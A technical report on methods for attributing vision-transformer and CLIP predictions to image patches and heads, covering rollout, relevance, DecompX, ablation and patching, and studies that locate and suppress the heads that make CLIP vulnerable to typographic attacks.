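Bu and Gandelsman find that one direction is enough to describe the output of each neuron-head pair. When they replaced every pair's output with its projection on a single direction, plus a constant, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7 per cent. This follows from the formula, because the part in brackets is one number and $W_n^h$ is the same for every image. A neuron's total over all heads can vary along several directions, and keeping only the main one reduced accuracy to 66.9 per cent. They also found that few pairs matter much for classification. Accuracy fell by only about 5 per cent when they kept the most important fifth of the pairs and averaged the rest.

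Some pairs seem to be more specific than their neurons. One neuron responds most to butterflies, but its output through one head is largest for butterflies on clothing. This wasn't apparent from the text vectors, since the pair's direction matches "butterfly" far better than "butterfly clothing". Because the direction is fixed, the formula suggests that the specificity comes from the number in brackets, which is large only when the head attends to places where the neuron is active. Finding out when that happens requires looking at images, and even then, the strongest images for some pairs include unrelated subjects.

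Multiplying maps of neuron activity by maps of the heads' terms gave an mIoU of 26.2 on PASCAL Context, a segmentation dataset. The earlier method MaskCLIP reached 22.8 with the same network, and the best method for CLIP's vision transformers reached 40.1. The split into terms covers only the pooling layer, because every earlier block of the ResNet applies a non-linear function after the residual addition.

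## Tracing contributions back through earlier layers to the image

Attention mixes the patch tokens in every layer, so the weighted value term at position $i$ shows that the class token received information from that position, but not which image patch the information originally came from.

Suppose one patch token contributes 0.6 to a class score, and its content comes from two image squares, its own and one other. Each square should get credit in proportion to how much it supplied of the content that affects the score. Let the token be (4, 1), the sum of (4, 0.3) from its own square and (0, 0.7) from the other, and suppose that the head uses only the second entry, multiplied by 0.6. The token's own square then gets 0.18 and the other gets 0.42. If we instead divide the credit in proportion to the lengths of the two vectors, 4.01 and 0.7, the token's own square gets 0.51 and the other only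 0.09, because the first vector owes most of its length to an entry that the head does not use.

Methods for tracing contributions back to the image differ mainly in what they pass from layer to layer. Most pass one number for each pair of tokens, and a few pass whole vectors.

### Multiplying attention weights

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed the simplest method, attention rollout. Let $\bar A^l$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, with one row for each token that the layer updates. Rollout mixes this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

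$$\hat A^l = \tfrac12 \bar A^l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^L \hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^1$$

The class token's row of the product has one number per square. To get that number, rollout multiplies the weights along each route from the square to the class token, then adds up the results. Suppose that in layer 1 patch B has a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on patch D, and that in layer 2 the class token has a weight of 0.5 on B. After mixing with the identity, these weights become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25. The routes through B in layer 2 therefore add 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 to square B's number and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 to square D's.

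Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model with six layers that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and measured the effect on the prediction. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, compared with 0.29 for the class token's attention weights in the last layer. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word to the class token. It did about as well as rollout (0.70), but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. The researchers also compared the methods with gradients on a compressed version of BERT trained to recognise sentiment. The correlations were all low, at 0.09 for the weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

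Rollout gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, regardless of its actual share. Over 12 layers, the share of a patch token carried through the residual connections alone shrinks to $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02 per cent. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) cites evidence that attention in BERT has a small impact compared with the residual connection, so rollout probably overstates the mixing in BERT.

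Rollout also ignores value vectors. It counts the full attention weight of a sink that writes almost nothing, as it would for patch A in the four-token example, and repeats this error in every layer. Its map is the same for every class. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because of the simplifying assumptions, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention weights, not of how the tokens change.

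### Weighting attention by its effect on a class

A gradient can supply both the missing values and the missing class. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to a head's output, then the gradient with respect to the weight on token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_j} = \langle \delta, u_j\rangle$$

where $u_j$ is the OV-transformed token. Multiplying by $\alpha_j$ gives $\alpha_j\langle\delta,u_j\rangle$, the projection of the weighted value term on $\delta$. In the last layer, if we ignore the final MLP and freeze the normalisation scale, $\delta$ is the class direction, and this product is exactly the token's term in the sum for the class score.

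Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, built a method on such gradients. In place of the attention weight, they multiply the gradient by a relevance score $R$:

$$\bar A^l = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A^{l,h} \odot R^{l,h}\right)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar A^L \bar A^{L-1} \cdots \bar A^1$$

The plus sign means that negative entries become zero, so the map can show evidence for a class but not against it. In the four-token example, zeroing them keeps patch B's +0.4 for dog over cat but drops C's −0.3, which leaves 0.4 instead of the head's actual contribution of 0.1.

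The relevance score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that start with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and pass it backwards. Each input of an operation receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output:

$$R_j = \sum_i x_j\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{R_i}{y_i}$$

The propagation rule keeps the total relevance constant through a weighted sum. Transformers also multiply two computed quantities, the attention weights and the values. In that case the rule gives each factor the full relevance, so the total doubles. Residual additions keep the total constant but can produce very large relevances. For example, if the two branches contribute 100 and −99 to an output of 1, they receive relevances of 100 and −99.

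Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance of the two branches to prevent both problems. In the example, the branches end up with moderate relevances of 0.503 and 0.497, but the branch that lowered the output by 99 has a positive relevance almost as large as the other's. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also propagates relevance, with its own rules for softmax and for products.

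TokenTM, the method that Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) propose in *Token Transformation Matters*, adds the effect of the OV matrix explicitly. It multiplies each attention weight by

$$\frac{\lVert u_j\rVert}{\lVert x_j\rVert}\cdot\frac{e^{\cos(x_j,u_j)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(x_k,u_k)}}$$

and then by the positive part of the gradient. The first factor measures how much the head lengthens the token, and the second how well the result stays aligned with the original. An MLP gets a matrix of the same kind, without attention weights. Wu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in segmentation and masking tests.

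The TokenTM paper's criticism that existing methods overlook the transformed tokens is fair for rollout. It is less fair for gradient-based methods, because $\langle\delta,u_j\rangle$ already depends on the length and direction of $u_j$, so TokenTM counts the length twice. It is also not obvious that alignment with the original token should raise a contribution, since a head that converts a "fur" feature into a "dog" feature may have to change the direction completely.

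The second factor has another consequence. Its values add up to 1 over all tokens, so with 197 tokens they average 0.005. Each layer's matrix then has the form $I + \epsilon B$ with a small $\epsilon$, and two layers give

$$(I+\epsilon B_2)(I+\epsilon B_1) = I + \epsilon(B_1+B_2) + \epsilon^2 B_2B_1$$

Only the last term includes content that moves from one patch to another and then to the class token. Unless long vectors or large gradients compensate, the formula as printed gives almost no weight to the mixing it is meant to trace.

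### Carrying whole vectors

Several methods for text keep rollout's multiplication but replace the attention weights with better measures of each token's contribution. *GlobEnc* (2022) uses the lengths of transformed vectors and includes the residual connections and layer normalisations. *GlobEnc* also found that BERT's two normalisations in each layer counteract each other, so including only one distorts the result. ALTI, the method of *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, scores each vector by its distance from the output of the attention block. Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the direction of the layer's outputs changes, which also takes the MLP into account.

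All three reduce a vector to a single number before passing it on, which caused the error in the opening example. The vector from the token's own square received most of the credit because it was long, but a vector's length doesn't indicate which part of it a later head will use.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid the loss by splitting every token into one vector per source and carrying all these vectors through the network. In this report's notation, with $x_{j\leftarrow k}$ for the part of the normalised token $j$ that comes from source $k$, attention adds to token $i$

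$$a_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=0}^{N}\alpha_{ij}^{h}\,W_{OV}^{h}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}$$

The residual connection adds this to the part that token $i$ already had from source $k$. Layer normalisation subtracts each part's own mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole token, which is again the frozen scale. Biases don't come from any source, so DecompX divides each bias among the sources in proportion to the absolute value of the dot product between the bias and each source's vector. This rule is a convention, as is any other way of dividing up a constant.

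MLPs need another convention because their activation function is non-linear. For each hidden neuron, DecompX divides the output by the input and multiplies each source's part of the input by this ratio. Suppose square 1 contributes 3 to a neuron's input and square 2 contributes −2. The total input is 1, which GELU, a common activation function, turns into 0.84, so the squares get 2.52 and −1.68. These parts add up to the output, but they don't show how much the output would change if one square were removed. Without square 1 it would fall by only 0.89, and without square 2 it would rise by 2.15.

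Applying the same steps to the classifier gives a positive or negative number for each source and class. For each class, these numbers add up exactly to the class score. In ViT-Base, the method would carry 197 × 197 vectors of 768 entries through each layer, about 30 million numbers instead of 151,000. The vector that starts at square $k$ also includes its position embedding, so part of the contribution credited to the square would come from the embedding, which is the same in every image.

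DecompX freezes the attention weights, so it gives a patch no credit for drawing attention away from other tokens.

On a sentiment task with BERT, Modarressi and colleagues masked the words each method ranked highest and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. It fell by 0.627 with DecompX, 0.416 with ALTI, 0.340 with integrated gradients (a standard gradient method) and 0.307 with GlobEnc. Adding the MLPs to GlobEnc raised its result only to 0.326. A version of DecompX without MLPs, biases or the classifier still beat GlobEnc, so carrying vectors through the layers accounts for part of the improvement. These results are for English text classification, and Modarressi and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work.

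| Method | Passed between layers | Value vectors | Residual connection | MLP | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | One number per pair of tokens | No | Fixed at one half | No | None |
| Chefer and colleagues | One number per pair, for one class | Through gradient and relevance | Identity matrix | Through gradient and relevance | Positive only |
| GlobEnc | One number per pair | Length | Yes | No | None |
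| ALTI | One number per pair | Distance from output | Yes | No | None |
| TokenTM | One number per pair, for one class | Length, direction and gradient | Identity matrix | Length and direction | Positive only |
| DecompX | One vector per pair | Yes | Yes | Slope of each neuron | Both |

### Following a neuron forwards

One can also start in the middle of the network, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt did with the second-order effects of CLIP's neurons, which reach the class token through later heads. Suppose neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i$ at token $i$ and writes in the direction $w^n$. Leaving out the normalisation's constant and each vector's mean, its second-order effect is

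$$\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{l',h}\,W_{OV}^{l',h}\left(A_i^{l'}\odot p_i\,w^n\right)$$

where $A_i^{l'}$ is the scale that normalisation applies to token $i$ before attention layer $l'$.

The second-order effect doesn't lead back to the image, because the neuron's input is a token that earlier layers have already mixed with others. It also covers only routes that pass through one later head. In a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, content can pass through each layer by the residual connection or by one of the heads, which gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, routes even without MLPs. Methods that work layer by layer add up all these routes without listing them.

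### Networks with less mixing

Instead of tracing the mixing afterwards, researchers have built networks that mix less. In the Hindered Transformer (HiT), Jeanneret and colleagues let only the class token use attention, and only the patches use MLPs. Leaving out normalisation, each block computes

$$z_0^l = z_0^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}\!\left(z_0^{l-1};\, z_1^{l-1},\dots,z_N^{l-1}\right), \qquad z_i^l = z_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{MLP}\!\left(z_i^{l-1}\right) \;\; (i \ge 1)$$

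Patch tokens do not attend to one another, so patch token $i$ and the vector it contributes to the class token depend only on square $i$ at every depth. The attention weight on that vector also depends on the other squares, because the class token's query contains information from the whole image and the softmax normalizes over all the patches.

The restriction is expensive. The table gives accuracy in per cent for HiT and for the ordinary vision transformer DeiT-III.

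| Dataset | HiT-B | DeiT-III-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.0 | 83.6 |
| Birds (CUB) | 79.0 | 84.9 |
| Dogs | 86.8 | 94.0 |
| Cars | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| Aircraft | 79.8 | 85.3 |

Even HiT's 75.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet depends on some mixing of tokens. The network averages neighbouring tokens in two-by-two blocks as it goes deeper, and without this pooling it reaches only 71.5 per cent. Because of the pooling, the map divides a merged token's credit equally among the squares it came from, regardless of which held the evidence. In a smaller version of the network, replacing the average with a learned convolution raised accuracy from 65.6 to 75.9 per cent, but the convolution entangles the patches again. Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that HiT hadn't finished learning, so training may explain part of its gap to DeiT-III.

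*From independent patches to coordinated attention* makes the amount of mixing adjustable. Every head's output has to pass through a noisy channel before it reaches a patch, and training minimises

$$\ell_{\text{class}} + \beta\sum(\text{information cost of each head's message to each patch})$$

The experiments used ImageNet-100 and a ViT-Tiny with 36 heads that classifies from the average patch instead of a class token. The network's accuracy was 78.2 per cent unmodified and 69.2 per cent without any attention. From that lower figure, accuracy rose one to two points with about one nat (1.44 bits) of information for every ten patches, and about two more with one nat per patch.

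Without attention, the patches of one image often favoured more than 50 different classes in total. At $\beta = 10$, only one head remained active, and its message to a patch seemed to signal that similar patches occurred elsewhere in the image. When 4, 16 and 64 copies of a patch were pasted into a picture, the message shifted further with each increase.

In a network with such a tight limit on information, a patch token consists almost entirely of content from its own square. But a small amount of information can still have a large effect on the class score. For example, one bit indicating that a pattern repeats may change how the next MLP processes the whole patch.

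SAP-ViT, which Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) present in *SAP-ViT* for medical images, keeps full attention between tokens and changes how the network reaches its prediction. A small MLP gives each final patch token a weight $\alpha_i$, the weights add up to 1, and the class score is

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,\langle w_k, z_i^L\rangle$$

Training also penalises weights that spread over many patches. SAP-ViT lost no accuracy on four datasets. Its accuracy was 99.3 per cent on brain scans, compared with 97.3 per cent for an ordinary vision transformer, and 87.8 per cent on a small set of breast ultrasound images, compared with 78.0 per cent for the ordinary model.

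The sum is exact for the final patch tokens, but each of these tokens already mixes information from other patches, as much as in any other network. To trace contributions back to the image, Zhang and colleagues train a second model that takes a patch's first and last states and estimates the context the patch picked up in between. They compare this estimate with the first state of every patch and credit the patches whose first states resemble it. They describe the result as an approximate association, not causal attribution.

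Their training objective is another reason for caution, because part of it pulls the estimated context towards the first state of the same patch, although the estimate is supposed to capture what came from elsewhere. The comparison will therefore tend to favour the patch itself and others that look like it, and similar appearance is weak evidence that content moved from one patch to another.

### Deletion and insertion tests

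Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary vision transformer, so researchers test maps by masking parts of the image. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked parts first and records the network's confidence or accuracy at each step. An insertion test starts from a masked image and restores the highest-ranked parts first. Each test's score is the average confidence or accuracy across the steps, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

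Chefer and colleagues tested relevance maps on ViT-Base by masking between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. The second column of their results covers masking the least relevant pixels first, where accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

| Map | Highest-ranked pixels masked first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
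| Attention weights, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |

The last two rows show that tracing back through all the layers improves the scores by only 1.0 and 1.7 points over using the last layer alone. Most patch tokens may still hold mainly content from their own surroundings, or the method may be poor at following the content that moved, but this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

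The 2025 and 2026 results come from the developers of new networks. Jeanneret and colleagues compared three maps on the same HiT network, so only the maps differ. These are the scores for dog photographs with two masking methods.

| Map | Insertion, zeros | Deletion, zeros | Insertion, blur | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiT's own terms | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| GradCAM | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
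| Rollout | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Since attention moves nothing between patches in HiT, rollout reduces to an average of attention weights. It still ranks last, including on ImageNet, where its insertion score with zeros is 0.40, compared with 0.57 for HiT's own terms. So mixing between patches can't be the main reason it fails. A more likely reason is that rollout leaves out the value vectors and the class.

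Zhang and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better. Their baselines include LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance from the network's response to many altered images.

| Map | Brain scans | COVID X-rays | Pneumonia X-rays | Breast ultrasound | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-ViT | 0.333 | 0.228 | 0.130 | 0.171 | 0.216 |
| LIME | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.248 | 0.066 | 0.143 |
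| Rollout | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.067 | 0.132 |
| GradCAM | 0.117 | 0.055 | 0.187 | 0.163 | 0.131 |
| SHAP | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.076 | −0.013 | 0.055 |

SAP-ViT has the best mean, but its map explains a different network from the other four, which all explain an ordinary vision transformer. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that insertion and deletion curves aren't comparable between networks whose confidence behaves differently, and they normalise the curves when they compare networks. SAP-ViT's lead comes entirely from insertion. On brain scans, its insertion score is 0.733 against rollout's 0.554, but its deletion score of 0.400 is slightly worse than rollout's 0.371, and it doesn't have the best deletion score on any of the four datasets. A network whose confidence recovers quickly on partly masked images would produce this pattern even with a mediocre map. Running rollout on SAP-ViT would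 show how much of the lead comes from the map.

A more general objection is that a photograph with half its squares missing is unlike anything in the training data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a drop in confidence may reflect the strange input instead of the lost evidence. For text, Modarressi and colleagues reduce the problem by masking words with a symbol that BERT saw during training, but ordinary image classifiers have no such symbol. In the test on dogs, switching the mask from zeros to blur raised HiT's deletion score from 0.13 to 0.27 and shrank its insertion lead over GradCAM from 0.04 to 0.01. The maps ranked in the same order with both masks, but the choice of mask affects the scores about as much as the choice of map.

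Masking a square also doesn't measure its share of the original score, because near-duplicate squares can provide the same information. Both tests use only the order in which a map ranks the squares, so they don't check the sizes of the credits. A method that returned 0.51 and 0.42 for two squares would score the same as one that returned 0.43 and 0.42.

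## Testing an attributed path by changing the computation

Deletion and insertion tests change the image, which alters every token at once. A more direct way to test a path through the network is to keep the image fixed and change a single head.

An additive split describes one run of the network and gives only a head's direct effect. To measure the head's total effect, researchers run the network again with the head's output changed, let the later layers recompute, and compare the final output with that of the first run.

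### Four kinds of intervention

Each kind replaces the head's output with something else, and the result depends on the replacement. In the four-token example, the head's output was (0.56, 0.46), which favours dog over cat by 0.1. Suppose that its average output over a large dataset is (0.5, 0), and its output for a certain picture of a cat is (0.2, 0.6).

| Intervention | What the head writes | Dog minus cat |
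|---|---|---|
| None | (0.56, 0.46) | 0.10 |
| Zero-ablation | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean-ablation | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| Activation patching from the cat picture | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.40 |
| Reweighting, class token's own weight raised to 0.4 | (0.37, 0.31) | 0.07 |

Zero-ablation sets a head's output to zero. This also removes the part of that output that is the same for every image. Later layers were trained with this constant part present, so a large effect may only mean that they depend on it. This was the case in Jiang and colleagues' experiment with high-norm tokens, where fixed vectors restored all the accuracy lost through zeroing.

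Mean-ablation keeps the constant and removes only what is specific to the image. In the example, zero-ablation lowers the margin by 0.1 while mean-ablation raises it by 0.4, because the head usually raises the margin for dog much more than it does here. But the average may be a vector that the head never writes. A head that writes (2, 0) for half of the images and (−2, 0) for the rest has an average of (0, 0). The average also depends on the dataset. If every image in the dataset contains text, the average includes the head's response to text, and mean-ablation leaves that response in place.

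Activation patching runs the network on a second image and inserts the head's output from that run into the run on the first image. The two images should differ only in the property being tested. A head that detects stripes will seem irrelevant if both images have stripes.

Reweighting changes the attention weights and keeps the value vectors. The version in the table sets the weight of the class token's own term and scales the patches' weights so that all the weights add up to 1. The output shrinks without changing direction only because the class token's OV-transformed vector is (0, 0). If that vector were (0, 3), its contribution to the cat score would rise from 0.3 to 1.2, and the change in the score would combine the loss of patch content with this gain from the class token.

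### Compensation by later layers

A part can carry a lot of information and still have a small total effect. Suppose two heads both pass information about the written word "banana" to the class token, and a later MLP adds 2 to the banana score if either head supplies it. Removing both heads lowers the score by 2, but removing only one leaves it unchanged, so a researcher who removes heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

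In this example, the backup already existed before the change. In other cases, removing an earlier part changes what a later layer writes, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt inferred for CLIP's neurons, or other patches become sinks in place of the original ones.

To tell whether a head is irrelevant or the model compensates for its removal, one can compare the total effect of removing it with the effect on the finished sum, where nothing can respond. One can also remove the suspected substitutes together, but this quickly requires many tests, since the 144 heads of ViT-Base form 10,296 pairs. Researchers therefore usually rank the heads first and add them to the removed group one by one. This search can miss both heads in the banana example, because neither helps until the other is removed.

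### How written text reaches the class token

Typographic attacks are photographs with the name of another object written on them. They are well suited to interventions because the experimenter knows where the text is and has the same picture without it.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how image information reaches the class token in five OpenCLIP models. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each ImageNet-100 image. They then trained two linear classifiers (probes) on the class token at every layer, one to name the object and one to name the written word. The object probe improved gradually with depth. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, improved sharply in the second, and exceeded 99 per cent accuracy at the end. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes and MLPs tended to lower it, which fits the rule that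 image content can enter the class token only through attention.

A probe shows that the class token contains the word, but not which heads brought it or whether the prediction uses it. To find candidate heads, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of the class token's attention to patches falls on text:

$$T = \sum_{\text{images}} \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{text}} \alpha_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i}$$

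The scores come from 10,000 photographs with text added in the two lowest rows of patches. In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, and the word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after these heads. However, because the text is always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom edge of every picture also scores high.

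Hufe and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and kept each change if accuracy on the attacked images rose. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had dropped by one point or when ten heads in a row had not helped. They zeroed only what a head writes into the class token, so the patch tokens still exchange information about the text, and any head they did not zero can still pass it to the class token.

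The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100. The last column is a comparison in which the researchers left the network unchanged and blurred the writing that a text detector found.

| Model | Heads zeroed | Clean images | Images with text | Text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.36 → 75.00 | 46.94 → 66.84 | 68.52 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.76 → 79.52 | 51.90 → 72.22 | 75.12 |
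| ViT-H | 24 | 83.74 → 83.40 | 54.08 → 75.34 | 79.98 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.24 → 82.58 | 46.70 → 68.76 | 79.56 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.06 → 84.72 | 61.90 → 78.64 | 80.84 |

The gain reaches 22.06 points in ViT-G. No model loses a full point on one clean dataset, but losses on others reach 1.74 points, for ViT-L on aircraft types. Hufe and colleagues report zeroing at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads. That maximum is for ViT-L, at 29 of 288 heads. However, 288 is the total for 12 heads in each of the 24 layers, and ViT-L has 16 per layer. If the search covered all 384 heads, the share was 7.6 per cent.

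Blurring the text removes the word but not the damage from covering part of the picture, so the gain from blurring is a rough benchmark for how much of the text's influence the heads carry. Zeroing the heads achieves 92 per cent of that gain in ViT-B, 82 to 88 per cent in ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-bigG, and 67 per cent in ViT-G. So at least in ViT-G, either a substantial part of the text's influence takes another route or the search missed heads that substitute for each other.

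If these heads carry text information, zeroing them should also make the models worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues tested this on pictures of words, with a short list of candidate words for each picture. ViT-B's accuracy fell by 30.5 points to 25.0 per cent, and ViT-H's by 12.2 points to 51.3 per cent. This is good evidence for the heads' role, because general damage would also have lowered accuracy on clean photographs. The same method helped a medical version of ViT-L that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, added text lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and zeroing the heads raised it to 81.4 per cent.

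### Changing the dose

Hufe and colleagues also noticed that the highest-scoring head in ViT-B puts more total attention weight on the patches when the picture contains text, and more on the class token when it doesn't. Across ordinary ImageNet pictures, the distribution of the patches' total weight had two peaks, and the pictures in the upper peak contained incidental text such as watermarks. The class token seems to serve as this head's sink when the picture contains no text.

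This suggested a test with intermediate doses. In the heads their search had found, the researchers set the class token's weight on itself to a fixed value $\lambda$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and rescaled the patches:

$$\alpha_0' = \lambda, \qquad \alpha_i' = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j} \quad (i \geq 1)$$

As $\lambda$ rose, the written word lost influence, and as $\lambda$ fell, it gained influence. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, which contradicts both the formula and the main text.)

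The strengthening at low $\lambda$ is particularly useful evidence because disruption of the network could explain why zeroing a head helps, but it would hardly make a written word more influential. The test scales all patches by the same factor, so it doesn't separate the effect of the text patches from that of the others. Holding $\lambda$ fixed and moving weight from text patches to other patches would separate them.

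### Choosing heads by what they write

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* objects to ranking heads by attention, because a head can give a text patch a large weight while passing on something other than the text. This objection applies to the order in which Hufe and colleagues tried the heads and to the heads their search never reached. It is weaker for the heads they kept, because they tested each one by zeroing it.

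The study instead trains a sparse dictionary for the heads in the last fifth of the layers, which expresses a head's output as a combination of a few learned features. It then collects the images that activate each feature most and averages the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors. Images that activate a feature for Siamese cats resemble each other, while images that share only some lettering do not. A head counts as a text head if its average similarity, called the Clarity Score, is more than one standard deviation below its layer's mean. This method doesn't require labels or pictures with added text.

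A second score, the text attribution score, does use added text, which the study places along one edge of each picture. For each token, the study computes the rate at which a feature grows as the token's attention score rises. Training adjusts attention scores by the same kind of rate, computed with the class direction instead of the feature's direction. The text attribution score compares the average positive rate on text patches with the average on the other patches. It takes the value vectors into account, so the objection to attention weights doesn't apply to it.

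To check the scores, the study suppressed one head at a time and measured how much accuracy under attack recovered. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and this recovery.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Text attribution | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Gradient attribution without a dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The dictionaries therefore add little to the ranking, although the Clarity Score requires them. The comparison doesn't include ranking by attention weight, so it doesn't test the objection to Dyslexify. Recovery after suppressing one head is also an imperfect standard, because heads that substitute for each other will appear unimportant.

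The study's controls support the worry about text in a fixed position. In ViT-B/16, adding a blank border instead of text gave a correlation of about 0.55, almost as high as with real words, so some of its text heads may be attending to edges. In ViT-H/14, borders without text gave at most 0.175, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for lettering. Scrambled letters produced nearly the same ranking as real words in ViT-B/16, which suggests the heads respond to the look of script rather than to readable words.

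The study then suppresses the chosen heads by setting $\lambda = 1$, so that they pass nothing from the patches to the class token. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five OpenCLIP models. RTA-100 has 1,000 attacked images. Disentangling and PAINT are small sets of photographs with sticky notes, and Text-D consists of ImageNet pictures to which an image editor added signs, speech balloons and the like.

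| Method | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify, run again | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, with gate | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The largest gain, 46.9 points, is for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling. Its 95 per cent interval, based on fewer than 200 images, is 39.4 to 54.4. The Clarity Score lowers performance on clean images by one point on average, but by 3.3 points for ViT-bigG/14.

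The gate in the last row is an addition that reduces this cost. It measures the length of what a head writes into the class token, which is the length of its summed weighted value terms:

$$\varphi(x) = \Big\lVert \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i\, W_O v_i \Big\rVert$$

The study computes the mean and standard deviation of this length for each chosen head on clean images. It then suppresses the head only for images where the length exceeds the mean by a set number of standard deviations. In the four-token example, the output has length 0.72. If the head's mean on clean images were 0.4 and its standard deviation 0.1, the output would be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. This gate reduced ViT-bigG/14's loss on clean images from 3.3 to 0.4 points. It also reduced ViT-H/14's gain on Disentangling to 38.1 points, from the headline figure of 46.9 obtained by suppressing the heads on every image.

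As a comparison, the label-free study drew 20 random groups of late heads for each model, each the same size as the group chosen by the Clarity Score. Suppressing the random groups changed accuracy on images attacked with text by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, but the best draw for ViT-H/14 gained 16.5. The chosen heads beat the best of the 20 draws in every model, though only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. Suppressing random groups also reduced accuracy on clean images by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points, much more than suppressing the chosen heads did. Higher accuracy on attacked images is therefore weak evidence for a head's role unless accuracy on clean images also holds up.

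### Circuits of connections

Zeroing a head cuts it off from every later part that reads its output. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, test single connections instead. They treat the network as a graph in which heads and MLPs are nodes, and a connection carries what one node added to the residual stream into the input of a later one. Because the stream is a sum, they can replace one sender's term for a single receiver and leave it unchanged for all the others. The input of node $v$ becomes

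$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u \in C_v} r_u(x) + \sum_{u \notin C_v} r_u(\tilde x)$$

Here $r_u$ is the output of node $u$, $x$ is the image, and $\tilde x$ is the same image with the object painted out. The set $C_v$ contains the nodes whose connections to $v$ belong to the circuit, the small part of the graph that is supposed to perform the computation.

Vi-CD is a form of activation patching. It starts with all the connections and tries replacing each in turn. If replacing a connection hardly changes the margin for the correct class, Vi-CD leaves it out of the circuit. To keep the search manageable, all heads in a layer share one input node, so a circuit can show that layer 9 reads from a certain head in layer 4 but not which of layer 9's heads does so.

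Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the network performs almost as well when only the circuit's connections carry content from the original image. They measure faithfulness by accuracy on images of the target class, and they also measure the fraction of connections the circuit keeps. In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections reached nearly perfect accuracy. The best competing method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy.

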